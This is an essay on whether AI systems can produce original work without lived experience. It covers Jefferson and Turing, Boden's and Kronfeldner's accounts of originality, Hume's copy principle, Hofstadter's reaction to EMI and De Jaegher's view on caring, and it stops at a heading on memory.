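# Experience, Second-Hand Knowledge and Originality in AI Systems

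## The argument from experience and its terms

The argument from experience holds that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cannot make original works about life. A person who writes about grief or hunger can draw on their own experience, whereas an AI system has been through neither and relies on what people have written and recorded. Critics conclude that its poems and stories can only rearrange what others have reported, however well written they are. The argument belongs partly to the philosophy of art, because it concerns originality, and partly to the theory of knowledge, because it depends on how much one person can learn from another's account. Its best-known early version about computers dates from 1949.

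### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's reply

On 9 June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at the University of Manchester, gave a lecture in London entitled *The mind of mechanical man*. Engineers at his university had just built one of the first electronic computers, and Jefferson thought that talk of "electronic brains" went beyond the evidence. He said he would accept a machine as the equal of a brain only when it produced a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", not through a lucky arrangement of symbols, and was aware of having done so. He held that no mechanism could feel grief when its valves (the glass tubes in early computers) fused. A machine might signal grief, but he dismissed such signalling as "an easy contrivance".

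The *Times* asked Manchester for an answer and got one from Alan Turing, a mathematician working on the university's computer. Turing did not think one could "draw the line about sonnets", though he allowed that the comparison was a little unfair, since another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet. Jefferson was still retelling the joke in 1960. Turing and Jefferson both attended a seminar at Manchester in October 1949, and notes from it survive as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. The philosopher Dorothy Emmet thought the vital difference was that a machine is not conscious. The mathematician Max Newman asked whether a machine could have produced Kurt Gödel's famous paper on the limits of formal proof, which seemed to him to require "an original set of syntheses". Newman's question about original work is separate from the question of whether a machine feels, and it takes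 an argument to connect them.

Turing replied in full the next year. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed the test that now bears his name, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing quoted Jefferson as the best statement of what he called the argument from consciousness. He answered that if the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to know that another man thinks is to be that man. People keep to the "polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of constantly arguing about this.

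He then imagined questioning a machine about a sonnet it had written, as a teacher might question a pupil to find out whether he has understood something or learnt it by rote. The sonnet opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner suggests a spring day instead, and the machine replies that the line would not scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call such answers an easy contrivance if the machine could keep them up.

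The point about other minds is a good answer to anyone who demands proof of feeling before granting thought, but it leaves open what a machine's sonnet would lack if the machine felt nothing. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges remarks in *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* that the test spared Turing from having to say what consciousness is, and Turing himself admitted that some mystery remained about it. The imagined examination doesn't settle the matter either, because everything the machine replies about winter and Christmas is in books, and someone who had never been cold could learn to say it. A defender of Jefferson can say that this is exactly the problem, while an opponent can answer that if such learning is enough to write the line and defend it, the poet never needed to have been cold.

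Turing dealt with originality under a different heading. Ada Lovelace had written in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work "was not simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He also criticised the common but mistaken assumption that anyone who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind, which leads people to see no merit in working them out. This defends synthesis, making something new by combining, comparing or extending other people's accounts, and the defence does not depend on whether the machine feels anything.

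Machines can now write sonnets. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) found that readers with training in the humanities did no better than chance at identifying which poems came from an AI system. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) found that native Czech speakers liked AI poems as much as human ones or more, yet gave lower ratings to poems they believed an AI had generated. What remains of Jefferson's demand is that the machine write the sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. If readers can't recognize AI poems from the text alone, the objection has to rest on where the poems came from or on what their maker knew.

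### The argument in four steps

Crosthwaite (2011), in *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters*, finds in Jefferson's passage the belief that a rich inner life shows itself above all in art. But Jefferson was arguing about whether machines think. An argument about originality also has to explain what a felt emotion contributes to a sonnet, and the usual answer is knowledge. One writer in *Fabula* (2026), a study in which working writers tried out an AI storytelling tool, objected to a picture of writing as riffing on "knowledge that is outside of you and not inside of you" rather than on lived experience. The full argument runs as follows.

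1. An original work about some part of life draws on knowledge of what that part of life is like.
2. Only having the experience gives that knowledge. Other people's accounts cannot.
3. AI systems have only other people's accounts.
4. So the works of AI systems about life cannot be original.

The conclusion follows only if step 1 means that an original work *must* draw on such knowledge. If original works merely tend to draw on it, the most that follows is that AI systems are at a disadvantage. The conclusion also doesn't cover works like Gödel's paper, which is not about what any part of life is like, so a machine could write its equal without refuting the argument. "Original" also has several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) distinguishes being new from not being copied, and a work may be one without the other.

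The knowledge in steps 1 and 2 is what-it-is-like knowledge, which means knowing how an experience feels to the one who has it. Philosophers have long disputed whether any description can convey it, using examples such as a colour scientist who has never seen colour and the inner life of a bat. Step 2 is a claim about the limits of testimony, which in philosophy means anything said or written from which others may learn. Second-hand knowledge is what a person knows because someone else reported it, not because she observed it or worked it out. Nearly everyone's knowledge of history and distant countries is second-hand, so step 2 has to be a claim about knowledge of how things feel, not about testimony in general.

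Steps 1 and 2 are not specific to machines, so they can be tested on people. A novelist who writes about a war that ended before her birth has only other people's accounts of it. If both steps hold without exception, her novel cannot be original about the war, and few readers would accept that. Her defender will probably reply that she has known fear and loss in other settings and can draw on them. That is reasonable, but it implies that experience of one thing plus accounts of another can be enough, and someone must then specify how much experience is needed, and of what.

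The argument from experience is often made alongside a different objection, about intention. The theorists whom *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) labels "denialist" hold that creativity requires intentional agency, and that people who call AI systems creative have failed to check for it. The psychologist Mark Runco calls such systems "pseudo-creative". The argument from experience concerns what the maker has to draw on, which is a separate matter from what the maker intends. A man born without a sense of smell can still intend to write about roses.

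### Felt experience and a record of results

"Experience" has two meanings that are easy to confuse in this argument. Phenomenal experience is felt, meaning there is something it is like to have it. The white paper in Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) treats this inner experience as the core concept of consciousness and gives it ethical weight because a being that has it may be able to suffer. Interactive experience is a record of acting on a world and registering the results, whether or not anything is felt. An "experienced" pilot has both, and people rarely need to separate them in ordinary speech.

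A thermostat has almost no experience of either kind. It acts on a room and registers the resulting temperature, but it keeps no record, so it responds to the thousandth cold night exactly as it did to the first. A chess program that learns by playing against itself starts with more or less random moves. After each game, it adjusts its internal numbers to make the moves that led to wins more likely. After millions of games, its strength comes from its own play, and no person told it what it has learned. The program has a great deal of interactive experience, but there is little reason to think that losing hurts it.

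Turing had already described machines that learn from "punishment" and "reward" signals, which make them less or more likely to repeat what they have just done. He noted that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". He had taught one such machine a few things, but thought his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. AlphaGo, a later and far stronger example, learned the board game Go partly from records of human games and partly by playing itself, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol. Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, takes its play as a case of machine creativity beyond that of human experts.

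A person in pain is the opposite case. Someone lying still with a toothache may be doing nothing and learning nothing, but they still feel the pain. The philosopher Wolfe Mays used the example of toothache in *Can Machines Think?*, an early answer to Turing. If a machine repeated "I feel toothache", he wrote, people would not give the words the weight they have from a human being, because such words stand for "a privacy of experience which we refuse to attribute to machines". They might suppose there was a gramophone record inside. Mays was surely right about how people would react in his day, but their refusal to attribute experience to a machine is not enough to show that the machine lacks it.

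The meaning of "experience" makes a large difference to step 3. If interactive experience can supply the knowledge that original work needs, then some AI systems, including the chess program, have a source besides other people's accounts. If the knowledge requires phenomenal experience, step 3 depends on whether any AI system is conscious, which is much harder to find out. Defenders of the argument usually mean phenomenal experience, or something close to it. *Human Creativity and AI* (2025) recounts the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's view that a machine's objectives come from a programmed utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a score), whereas human goals belong to a lived situation. On that view, a million games of chess would not count as experience in the relevant sense, because nothing in them matters to the program.

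### How developers make a language model

Step 3 is also a factual claim about how AI systems come to be. It fitted the older story-writing programs fairly well. Crosthwaite describes BRUTUS, which took eight years to develop and wrote stories of up to 500 words about betrayal. Its designers chose betrayal because they thought they could express it in logical form, unlike love, fear or regret. They supplied everything BRUTUS had to work with about human life.

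A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text. Its core is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. The numbers start out random. Developers feed the network passages from books, websites and other writing, and it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next fragment of a word). They then adjust the numbers slightly so that the word that came next would have received a higher probability. After trillions of such adjustments, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers usually train it on images as well, so that it connects pictures with words. Next, they usually have people compare its answers and choose the better ones, and adjust the numbers towards answers of the preferred kind. Finally, they usually train it on tasks such as mathematics problems, programming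 jobs or errands on a computer, often with software to check the outcome, and reinforce whatever led to success.

As Langland-Hassan explains, training leaves the model with statistical relationships among words, not a library of texts that it could cut up and paste together. Models can still reproduce some much-repeated passages word for word.

Most training text consists of other people's accounts in the plain sense that somebody told something. The phrase is a little narrow even for text, because a model also picks up how people joke, hesitate and change the subject, which nobody set out to report. Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023) argue that much of meaning lies in such common patterns of use, so a model of the patterns captures some of it, but only some, since written words are only one part of language use. Photographs fit the phrase less well, because a person decided to take the picture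 but nobody had to put the scene into words. Human ratings are an odd sort of account, since they report how people received the model's own answers. Practice on tasks is interactive experience, not an account. When a program that the model has written crashes, for example, the crash is a result of what the model did.

So step 3 is false if it is about everything a current model learns. It still holds in a narrower form, which is that a language model has only what people have written, recorded and judged to go on about what grief, cold or childbirth is like. Practice at programming doesn't change that. The narrower version also involves grounding, the connection of words or internal states to the things, sensations or actions they are about. A child wants and dislikes things for months before she has words for wanting and disliking, whereas a language model acquires the words first. Crosthwaite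 reports that some roboticists hope to follow the child's order by building machines that deal with their surroundings before they acquire language.

AI agents, language models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps, gather more results of their own. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, object that these agents still lack continual learning, the unending loop in which past experience shapes future experience. Engineers might one day add continual learning, which would answer this objection about interactive experience but probably not Dreyfus's.

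Langland-Hassan replies to this line of thought that human artists, too, are "trained" entirely on the works of others. Bob Dylan drew on Woody Guthrie, and Amy Winehouse on Billie Holiday, and nobody thinks them less original for it. The examples are good, but "entirely" assumes the point in dispute. The argument from experience is that Dylan's own life, and not only Guthrie's records, shaped his work.

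Step 1 concerns whether it did, which depends on what makes a work original and on the evidence that experience is a source of new ideas. Original work made from other people's accounts would count directly against this step. The sections on describing an experience and on second-hand knowledge examine step 2, that accounts cannot convey what an experience is like. The report then tests step 2 against two cases: blind and deafblind writers, and what language models learn about sensation and feeling. (Turing had already cited Helen Keller, who was deafblind, as proof that education needs only some form of two-way communication.) Step 3 depends on whether AI systems could have experience of their own. The sameness of much AI writing appears to support the conclusion in step 4, though it may have other causes. So does the separate idea that a work must come from someone who has lived the life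 it describes.

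## What makes a work original

Step 1 of the argument from experience is about original works. People call a work original for at least three reasons: it is unlike anything that existed before (*newness*), its maker reached it without copying it from anyone (*independence*), or it shows its maker's own outlook (*own viewpoint*).

Newness, independence and the expression of the maker's own outlook usually go together, but in unusual cases a work has some of them without the others. Suppose a student works out for herself that people could be free even if earlier causes fix everything they do, unaware that philosophers have long defended this view. Her idea is independent but not new. Suppose a poet who has read Emily Dickinson closely writes a poem that good critics would take for one of Dickinson's. The poem is new, since Dickinson never wrote it, but the outlook in it is hers. Suppose someone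 walking through a studio knocks paint onto a canvas and happens to make a fine picture. The picture is new and nobody copied it, but it doesn't express anyone's outlook.

### Newness

Psychologists mostly use what they call the standard definition of creativity, by which something is creative if it is both new and valuable. The value condition rules out things like a random string of letters, and Kant had already remarked that there can be "original nonsense". Some philosophers reject this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to torture them. They argue that the device is no good even for its own purpose but may still be creative.

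A creative thing must be new, but it can be new in some features and not others, and new to some people and not others. *Explaining creativity* (Kronfeldner, 2017) gives the example of a potter who makes one more pot of the usual local type. The pot did not exist before, but the potter has only followed a routine. Similarly, the imitation Dickinson is a new text in an old style. Margaret Boden, a philosopher who wrote about creativity and computers, distinguished what is new to its maker from what is new in all of history. Newton and Leibniz each worked out the calculus, and neither man's work was less creative because of the other's. Anything new in history must also have been new to its maker, but the student's idea shows that something can be new to its maker without being new in history.

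Boden also sorted creativity by how people arrive at something new. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as when someone first imagined a mermaid or when Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something that the rules of a style or a field already allowed. Her example is Dickens's description of Scrooge as "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". English grammar permits any number of adjectives before a noun, and Dickens used seven. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Schoenberg gave up the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in the same key, and Lobachevsky dropped one of Euclid's axioms. Both then produced work that had been impossible under the old rules.

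Experience is not part of any of these descriptions. Inventing the mermaid did not require the experience of being one. Dickens may well have known some misers, but Boden's account of how he used the adjectives would be the same if he had only read about them.

Some critics of AI creativity accept that AI systems can produce new things. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard denies that current systems are creative but allows that they may have a claim to novelty and value. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* mentions an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős and classes such results as "productivity", the power to form new structures. It reserves "creativity" for language use that is appropriate to a situation without being tied to any stimulus.

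Franceschelli and Musolesi take a more restrictive view in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. They argue that agents built on language models can combine and explore but cannot transform, because the model picks each step from what is probable in human language. That inference is weak because, as they note themselves, quite standard steps can produce a creative result. Their claim that such agents can prove new theorems from accepted premises but cannot form "original premises from sensed experience" is closer to the argument from experience. It may be right about some discoveries, but it is a claim about where new ideas come from, so evidence has to settle it, not the definition of newness. A poem about hunger, for example, can be unlike every earlier one even if its author has never gone hungry.

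### Independence

In *Conjectures on Original Composition* (1759), a letter to the novelist Samuel Richardson, the English poet Edward Young divided writers into originals, who imitate nature, and those who imitate other authors. An original work "grows, it is not made", he wrote, whereas imitators manufacture their works from other people's materials. He called learning borrowed knowledge and genius innate knowledge, and asked why people are born originals but "die Copies".

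Young wrote this two and a half centuries ago, but it seems to describe the predicament of a language model, since authors are most of what it has. His position was more careful than his slogans. He wanted writers to stop copying compositions, but he didn't require them to witness everything for themselves. He told poets to imitate Homer's method and leave the *Iliad* alone. He also asked whether a modern poet could really be imitating Homer if he wrote just as he would have written "if Homer had never been". That is a good test of independence, and the student with her theory of freedom passes it. Young admitted, too, that most of the Greek and Latin classics were imitations of works that have since disappeared. He called their authors "accidental Originals", because they copied but their works now seem new to readers. He argued that no painter could truly portray an angel because a painter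 can show only what has been seen "by his own, or others eyes", so he apparently accepted what other people had seen as a source.

Kronfeldner argues that originality is partial independence from the causal influence of an original, whether the maker met that original directly or learned it from somebody else. This explains what is right in Boden's idea of being new to the maker. A student who arrives at an idea that earlier philosophers had is original if their work did not influence hers. A forger who copies a painting she first saw this morning also makes something she has never made before, but her painting is causally dependent on the earlier one.

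The word "partial" is there because everyone learns from others. Kronfeldner's main example is the chemist August Kekulé, who reported that he found the ring structure of the benzene molecule after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. He had studied architecture, which may have trained his visual imagination, and he may have visited a zoo. She argues that these influences don't make his idea less original, because they had nothing to do with benzene. The philosopher Berys Gaut makes a similar point against Young. Children learn words and grammar from the people around them, but they use them to form sentences that nobody has said to them.

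A work can be independent even if its maker learned from others, as long as she didn't learn the very thing she then produced. By this standard, a language model that has learned about grief only from other people's writing can still write an independent poem about it, unless that poem or something close to it was in the training text. This is harder to check than it would be with a person, who can say roughly what she has read. A language model has usually trained on so much of what people have published that when it produces an existing idea, an outsider can't easily tell whether it rediscovered the idea or recalled it.

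Kronfeldner pairs originality with spontaneity, meaning partial independence from what the maker already knew. Her earlier paper *Creativity naturalized* says that a creative mind is also partly independent of experience. This is a difficulty for the argument from experience, because a writer who records exactly what happened to her, in her usual way, has copied no other author but has not gone beyond what she already had. A defender of the argument can reply that experience is the material a writer ought to go beyond. This is fair, but a writer can also go beyond other people's accounts.

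Under American copyright law, a work is original if its author created it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. The U.S. Supreme Court held this in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, had refused to license its listings to Feist, a publisher of directories. Feist copied them anyway, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to detect copying. Feist still won, because an alphabetical list of subscribers was not creative enough to qualify. The Court also wrote, "Originality does not signify novelty". If two poets who know nothing of each other write identical poems, both poems are original even though neither is novel.

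In its judgment, the U.S. Supreme Court also denied that gathering facts at first hand makes anything original. Census takers do not create their figures, and in a sense they copy them "from the world around them". Young had called writers original for imitating nature directly, whereas the Court looked for originality in the choice and arrangement of facts and in the words. Copyright sets a deliberately low bar, so the case is no guide to what makes a poem great, but it shows that courts can apply a notion of originality without asking whether the author's knowledge was first-hand.

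### Whether creativity requires intention

Gaut gives the example of a person who accidentally knocks over paint in a studio and makes a picture that is new, good and not copied from anything. Most people would hesitate to call that person creative. Gaut argues that the picture was pure luck, and that creating something takes an agent who acts on purpose. A tree may grow an elegant canopy, but it isn't acting, because it has no beliefs or desires. The philosophers Elliot Paul and Dustin Stokes argue that "creative" is a compliment, and that people earn compliments only for what they are responsible for. A snowboarder whose tracks happen to form a pleasing pattern when seen from above hasn't earned it. On their view, someone who admires an arrangement of stones on a beach as creative, and then learns that the waves left it there, has to take the word back, though she may still find the stones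 beautiful.

In *What is Creativity?*, Brainard treats creativity as a kind of successful exploration that only agents can achieve. In her paper on AI, she argues that it also takes curiosity, a motivation to pursue goods such as knowledge, and she finds neither agency nor curiosity in current AI systems. Engineers reward some learning programs for trying things they haven't tried before. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* treats this as a synthetic approximation and contrasts it with taking an interest in the task itself. These programs have a little curiosity in the sense of a tendency to seek out what they don't know, but whether a machine is curious in the sense of finding things interesting probably depends on whether it feels anything.

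Langland-Hassan objects that many artists describe their best work as something they did not intend. The songwriter Paul Simon said, "I consciously try not to think about what a song should say." A result can also be neither intended nor accidental. When someone strums a guitar in an open tuning, the strings sound a chord, which is no accident, although the guitar has no intentions. He argues that training tunes a neural network in a comparable way, and that genes and past experience have tuned the songwriter.

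The guitar example is a better argument than the songwriter examples. Simon presumably sat down meaning to write a song, even if he didn't know what would be in it, and Gaut requires no more than that. Gaut holds that following an exact plan leaves no room for creativity, so the purpose has to be fairly general. But if a general purpose is enough, an AI system working on a request for a song has something like one too, unless purposes have to be conscious. The philosopher Tom McClelland has called the dispute over that condition a "dialectical stalemate".

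James Pearson, Matthew Dennis and Marc Cheong try to get past the stalemate in *Creativity Reconsidered*. They agree with Gaut about the paint and reject the view that only the product matters, since it would make the clumsy visitor creative. They also think Langland-Hassan's tuning is not enough. A machine might produce one fine painting and then break down, or produce the same painting for ever, and no one would call it creative. They argue that people look for an *ability* to produce new and valuable things repeatedly, and not at random. A visitor who knocked over the paint a second time would probably just make a mess. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but *Wuthering Heights* took many smaller acts of invention, so readers can infer that she could have written another. A stated intention, a sensible explanation afterwards and a good response to obstacles are each good evidence of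 such an ability, though none is required.

They also answer the suggestion that any creativity in an AI system's work belongs to its programmers or to the person who typed the request. None of these people could foresee the result, and some systems rewrite the request before acting on it. Their appeal to ordinary usage is less convincing. They found that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017, and more common in news articles too. But as they admit, some of the writers using the phrase may be denying that creative AI exists.

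Praise remains a difficulty for defenders of the ability view. They propose that people who call an AI system creative approve of its ability without thinking that it deserves anything. Paul and Stokes could reply that people approve of a good vineyard in the same way, and that a compliment to a poet is something more. The ability view seems to explain the spilled paint better than the intention view does, but not praise. Which view is right matters a great deal to whether AI systems deserve credit, but it doesn't help the argument from experience much either way, because the visitor to the studio may have had a long and eventful life without that making the picture any more hers.

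### Own viewpoint

Langland-Hassan rejects the view that creativity requires consciousness or agency, but he suspects that if the products of AI lack anything essential to creativity, it is the expression of an individual perspective or character. People are interested in what a work reveals about whoever made it, and a model trained on nearly everything on the internet may have no distinctive voice. He expects that models trained on small, carefully chosen collections may give a stronger impression of one.

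A distinctive voice is not enough, though, because it may be someone else's. The imitation Dickinson has Dickinson's voice, and a model trained only on her poems and letters presumably would too. A parodist can add a mocking or fond attitude of his own, but the better the pastiche, the less of him there is in it. A work doesn't have to be new, either. The two poets in the Supreme Court's example wrote identical poems, but if each meant every word, each poem shows its author's outlook.

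What makes an outlook someone's own is harder to say, but its history must be part of the answer. How people see things depends on what has happened to them and what mattered to them about it, as well as on what they have read. Young thought that no two minds were alike by nature, and he counted as an author only someone who "thinks, and composes", not those who "only read, and write". Even the copyright judgment leaves some room for this. It cites an earlier ruling that anyone could reuse the historical facts in President Gerald Ford's autobiography, but not his "subjective descriptions and portraits of public figures". The law protected Ford's way of seeing the people involved, but not the facts, even though he had been there for them.

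The argument from experience is strongest here. If an original work about hunger has to show its maker's own outlook on hunger, a language model may be unable to produce one, because it probably has no outlook beyond a blend of other people's or a role it plays on request. What a person learns from reading is second-hand too, but she interprets it in light of her own life, and a model trained only on text has no comparable experience to draw on.

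The argument still needs more than this to reach its conclusion. A woman can have a view of war that is entirely her own because her father fought in one and would never talk about it. So an outlook on something does not by definition require having lived through it, although it may require having lived through something. (Whether readers are entitled to a writer who has lived what she describes is a separate question, about sincerity.) It is also not obvious that the experience behind an outlook has to be felt. A system that came to judge new cases by drawing on its own interactive experience would have a history that no other system shared. To rule out that history as a source of an outlook, a defender of step 1 has to say what living through something gives a writer that neither reading nor interactive experience could.

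## Experience as the source of new ideas

The simplest account is that living gives a writer material. On this view, a mind can only rearrange what came in through the senses and feelings, so a maker that had never sensed or felt anything would have only words to rearrange. Read this way, step 1 of the argument from experience is partly a claim about psychology, which researchers can test on people.

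### The copy principle

The classic statement of the view that ideas come from experience is in David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume divided the contents of the mind into impressions, the lively perceptions people have when they see, feel, love or hate, and ideas, the fainter ones they have when they remember or imagine. His main claim, which philosophers call the copy principle, is that ideas are copies of impressions. In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, he wrote that each simple idea matches an impression and that the mind forms complex ideas from simple ones. He thought imagination, though it seems unlimited, could only combine, rearrange, enlarge or reduce what experience had supplied.

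Someone who thinks of a golden mountain combines gold and a mountain, both of which she has encountered. The idea of a virtuous horse combines the shape of a horse with virtue, which Hume believed people know from their own feeling. He argued that even the idea of God comes from noticing goodness and wisdom in one's own mind and imagining them increased without limit.

Hume gave two arguments that ideas originate in impressions. First, he challenged anyone who disagreed to produce an idea without such an origin, and accepted that he would then have to find the impression behind it. Second, he argued that people who lack an experience also lack the corresponding idea. He used blind people and colour as an example, but this is doubtful given what blind people do understand about colour. He added that people who have never tasted wine have no notion of its taste, that a mild man can form no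 idea of "inveterate revenge", and that a selfish one can't easily conceive the heights of friendship. The claim about revenge is the closest to what critics of AI poetry have in mind, but it is also the least secure. Hume gave no evidence for it, and mild-mannered novelists have written convincing vengeful characters.

Hume remarked that if someone tells him a person is in love, he easily understands and forms "a just conception of his situation", though he would never mistake this for the passion itself. On his theory, he can understand because the words call up ideas he already has. A system with no impressions would have no ideas either, so when it wrote "golden mountain" it would only be joining two words. Hume recommended testing suspicious philosophical terms by asking what impression the supposed idea came from, and if language models have no impressions, everything they write fails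 that test.

The copy principle supports the argument from experience less than it seems to, because it gives experience no part in making anything new. The idea of a golden mountain is new because somebody joined gold to a mountain, and Hume credited the joining to the mind and will alone. Critics complain that AI systems merely recombine what they were given, but Hume thought this was true of everyone. Readers also have impressions of their own. If a machine had been the first to print the words "golden mountain", people who had seen gold and mountains would have got a new idea from them, whether or not the machine had one. Even if the copy principle is true without exception, it doesn't prevent such a machine from producing something new.

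### The missing shade of blue

Hume himself found an exception. He imagined a man who, in thirty years of sight, had seen every colour except one shade of blue. If all the other blues were laid out from darkest to lightest, the man would notice a gap, because the shades on either side of it would differ more than any other neighbouring pair. Hume thought few people would deny that the man could supply the missing shade from his own imagination.

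Hume couldn't treat the missing shade as a variety of an idea the man already has, because he had argued that each shade gives a distinct idea. If neighbouring shades gave the same idea, he reasoned, one could move by tiny steps from any colour to a very different one and would have to say that the two were the same. So the man arrives at a simple idea without the matching impression. Hume called the case "so singular" that it was hardly worth noticing, and did not change his maxim.

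Hume's missing shade of blue is not a very unusual case. He noted that sounds are ordered in the same way, and the same reasoning should apply to anything else that comes in degrees, such as warmth or saltiness. A person who has known small losses can perhaps partly imagine a large one, though grief may not lie on a single scale, and many bereaved people say that it was nothing like what they had expected. In each case, experiencing similar things and having a sense of their order can partly substitute for experiencing the thing itself. This helps a novelist write about a war that ended before she was born.

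Hume's exception for the missing shade of blue applies less well to a system that has never seen the neighbouring shades. Suppose a paint catalogue numbers its blues from one to twenty, darkest to lightest, and leaves out twelve. A model trained only on text could work out that a shade is missing and that it is lighter than eleven and darker than thirteen. But the man in Hume's example can see those two colours, whereas the model has only their numbers. A model trained on images could go further and print the missing shade correctly, with or without phenomenal experience. Whether it would then have the *idea* of the shade depends on whether it has such experience.

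### Hofstadter and the program that had never lived

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, asked for more than material. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he held that a program able to compose as Chopin or Bach did would have to make its own way through the world and feel its life as it went. According to UC Santa Cruz (1996), he thought that a program that became world chess champion would need full human intelligence too, and perhaps even consciousness. The chess half of this failed in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov without anyone having much reason to think it conscious. The argument about music takes longer to assess. It runs roughly like this:

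1. Deeply moving music expresses emotions that its composer has felt.
2. Nobody can learn to express emotion merely from the patterns in other people's music.
3. So a program that composed such music would have to have lived and felt for itself.

The first premise belongs to expression theories of art. The second concerns sources, and in 1995 Hofstadter came across an apparent counterexample to it. David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had been working since 1981 on Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, a program that wrote music in the style of existing composers. Hofstadter explains in *Sounds Like Bach* that EMI chops up a composer's pieces and reassembles the fragments under two main constraints. Each voice must flow from note to note much as it does in the source pieces, and each fragment must occupy a similar position in the new piece to the one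 it had in the original. He compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, in which the shapes must fit and the picture must also make sense.

Hofstadter played a mazurka that EMI had written in the style of Chopin. It seemed to him new, slightly nostalgic and not emotionally empty, and he was shaken that it came from a program that had "never lived a moment of life". On a lecture tour afterward, he played audiences short pieces by Bach and by EMI, and about a third of the listeners usually misjudged which was the real Bach. At the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory faculty took EMI's mazurka for Chopin's and Chopin's for the computer's. These were informal votes on a few selected pieces, so they are weak evidence of how good EMI was on average. But the second premise rules out such pieces entirely, so even one good mazurka counts against it.

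Hofstadter saw three possible explanations, all of them gloomy: Chopin, music, or the human mind was much shallower than he had thought. A fourth, which he doesn't list, is that the mazurka is moving for much the same reasons as Chopin's own, since EMI's fragments all came from him. Chopin's felt experience would have gone into the fragments, and EMI could reassemble them without any experience of its own. The mazurka would then be like the imitation Dickinson poem, a new work with someone else's outlook in it. Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that programs would turn up "no new kinds of beauty" for a long time, and an imitation of Chopin, however lovely, doesn't refute that.

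His later change of mind was about language. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023) recalls that he had been an energetic critic of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. But in the 2023 podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he told Kim that chatbots' words had begun to have meaning. In the 1960s he had written a program that generated random grammatical sentences, and had asked himself what was missing. His answer was that its words weren't tracking anything, whereas symbols come to mean something when they parallel the world consistently over a long time. He thought chatbots now did a great deal of this, despite blunders such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd (if *n* is 1, the number is 4). He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies "some degree of consciousness". He told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter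 on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that today's AI as a whole still frightened him.

Hofstadter still connects thinking with consciousness, though people sometimes cite his change of view as a surrender. He now considers machines closer to having both, and seems to have dropped the requirement that a system make its way through the world before its words can mean anything. His step from meaning to consciousness looks weak. A thermometer tracks temperature very consistently, and a chatbot tracks vastly more, but he doesn't explain why more tracking should at some point lead to feeling.

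### Living beings and things that matter

In *Information and Data Will Never Deliver Creativity* (2025), Hanne De Jaegher, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, argues that creativity arises from things mattering to whoever creates. Living beings care about things, most fundamentally, because they have to keep building themselves out of the world, finding food and avoiding poison. In her view, an AI system has no such concern, so nothing matters to it, and it only predicts and averages.

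De Jaegher starts from a radio interview with the Dutch musician Eric de Jong, who performs as Spinvis. De Jong played an AI-generated Baroque song and said he liked it because it was generic, a kind of average of all Baroque music. He took this as good news because it suggested that people's music is more generic than they think and that they might as well go back to making mistakes. But earlier he had described hearing Bach's *Badinerie* on the radio as a small boy and trying to write down names he couldn't yet spell. His mother took him out that same day to buy the record. De Jaegher thinks making music is much more like this story than like his theory about averages.

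What matters to a person could lead to new ideas by changing what they notice. In her best example, which has nothing to do with art, she decides to go on more forest walks and starts to notice hiking boots and bear spray. This fills a gap in Hume's account, because his four operations produce combinations of ideas but do not include choosing among them. Anyone who can compound and transpose freely can produce endless combinations, nearly all of them worthless.

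The weak point in De Jaegher's argument is her claim that only a being that has to stay alive can have concerns. She moves quickly from metabolism to forest walks and the love of music, though the gap between them is large. People have gone hungry for their art. She could answer that evolution gave animals the ability to care because it helped them survive, and that people now use it for other things. That is probably true, but it only explains how animals came to care. She would need a further argument to show that nothing else could. Choosing also doesn't always require caring. A chess program discards millions of bad moves without caring about them, and human ratings train a language model to prefer some sentences to others. She can fairly say that preferences learned from ratings are borrowed. That is a good reason not to call the result the model's own viewpoint, but a weaker reason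 not to call it new.

A model learns which notes tend to follow which in a given context, and it can produce uncommon sequences as well as common ones. Calling this averaging is not quite right, because a literal average of all Baroque pieces would be an indistinct blur of notes. De Jong's song may well have been generic, but prediction alone would not explain why.

### Memory, amnesia and imagery

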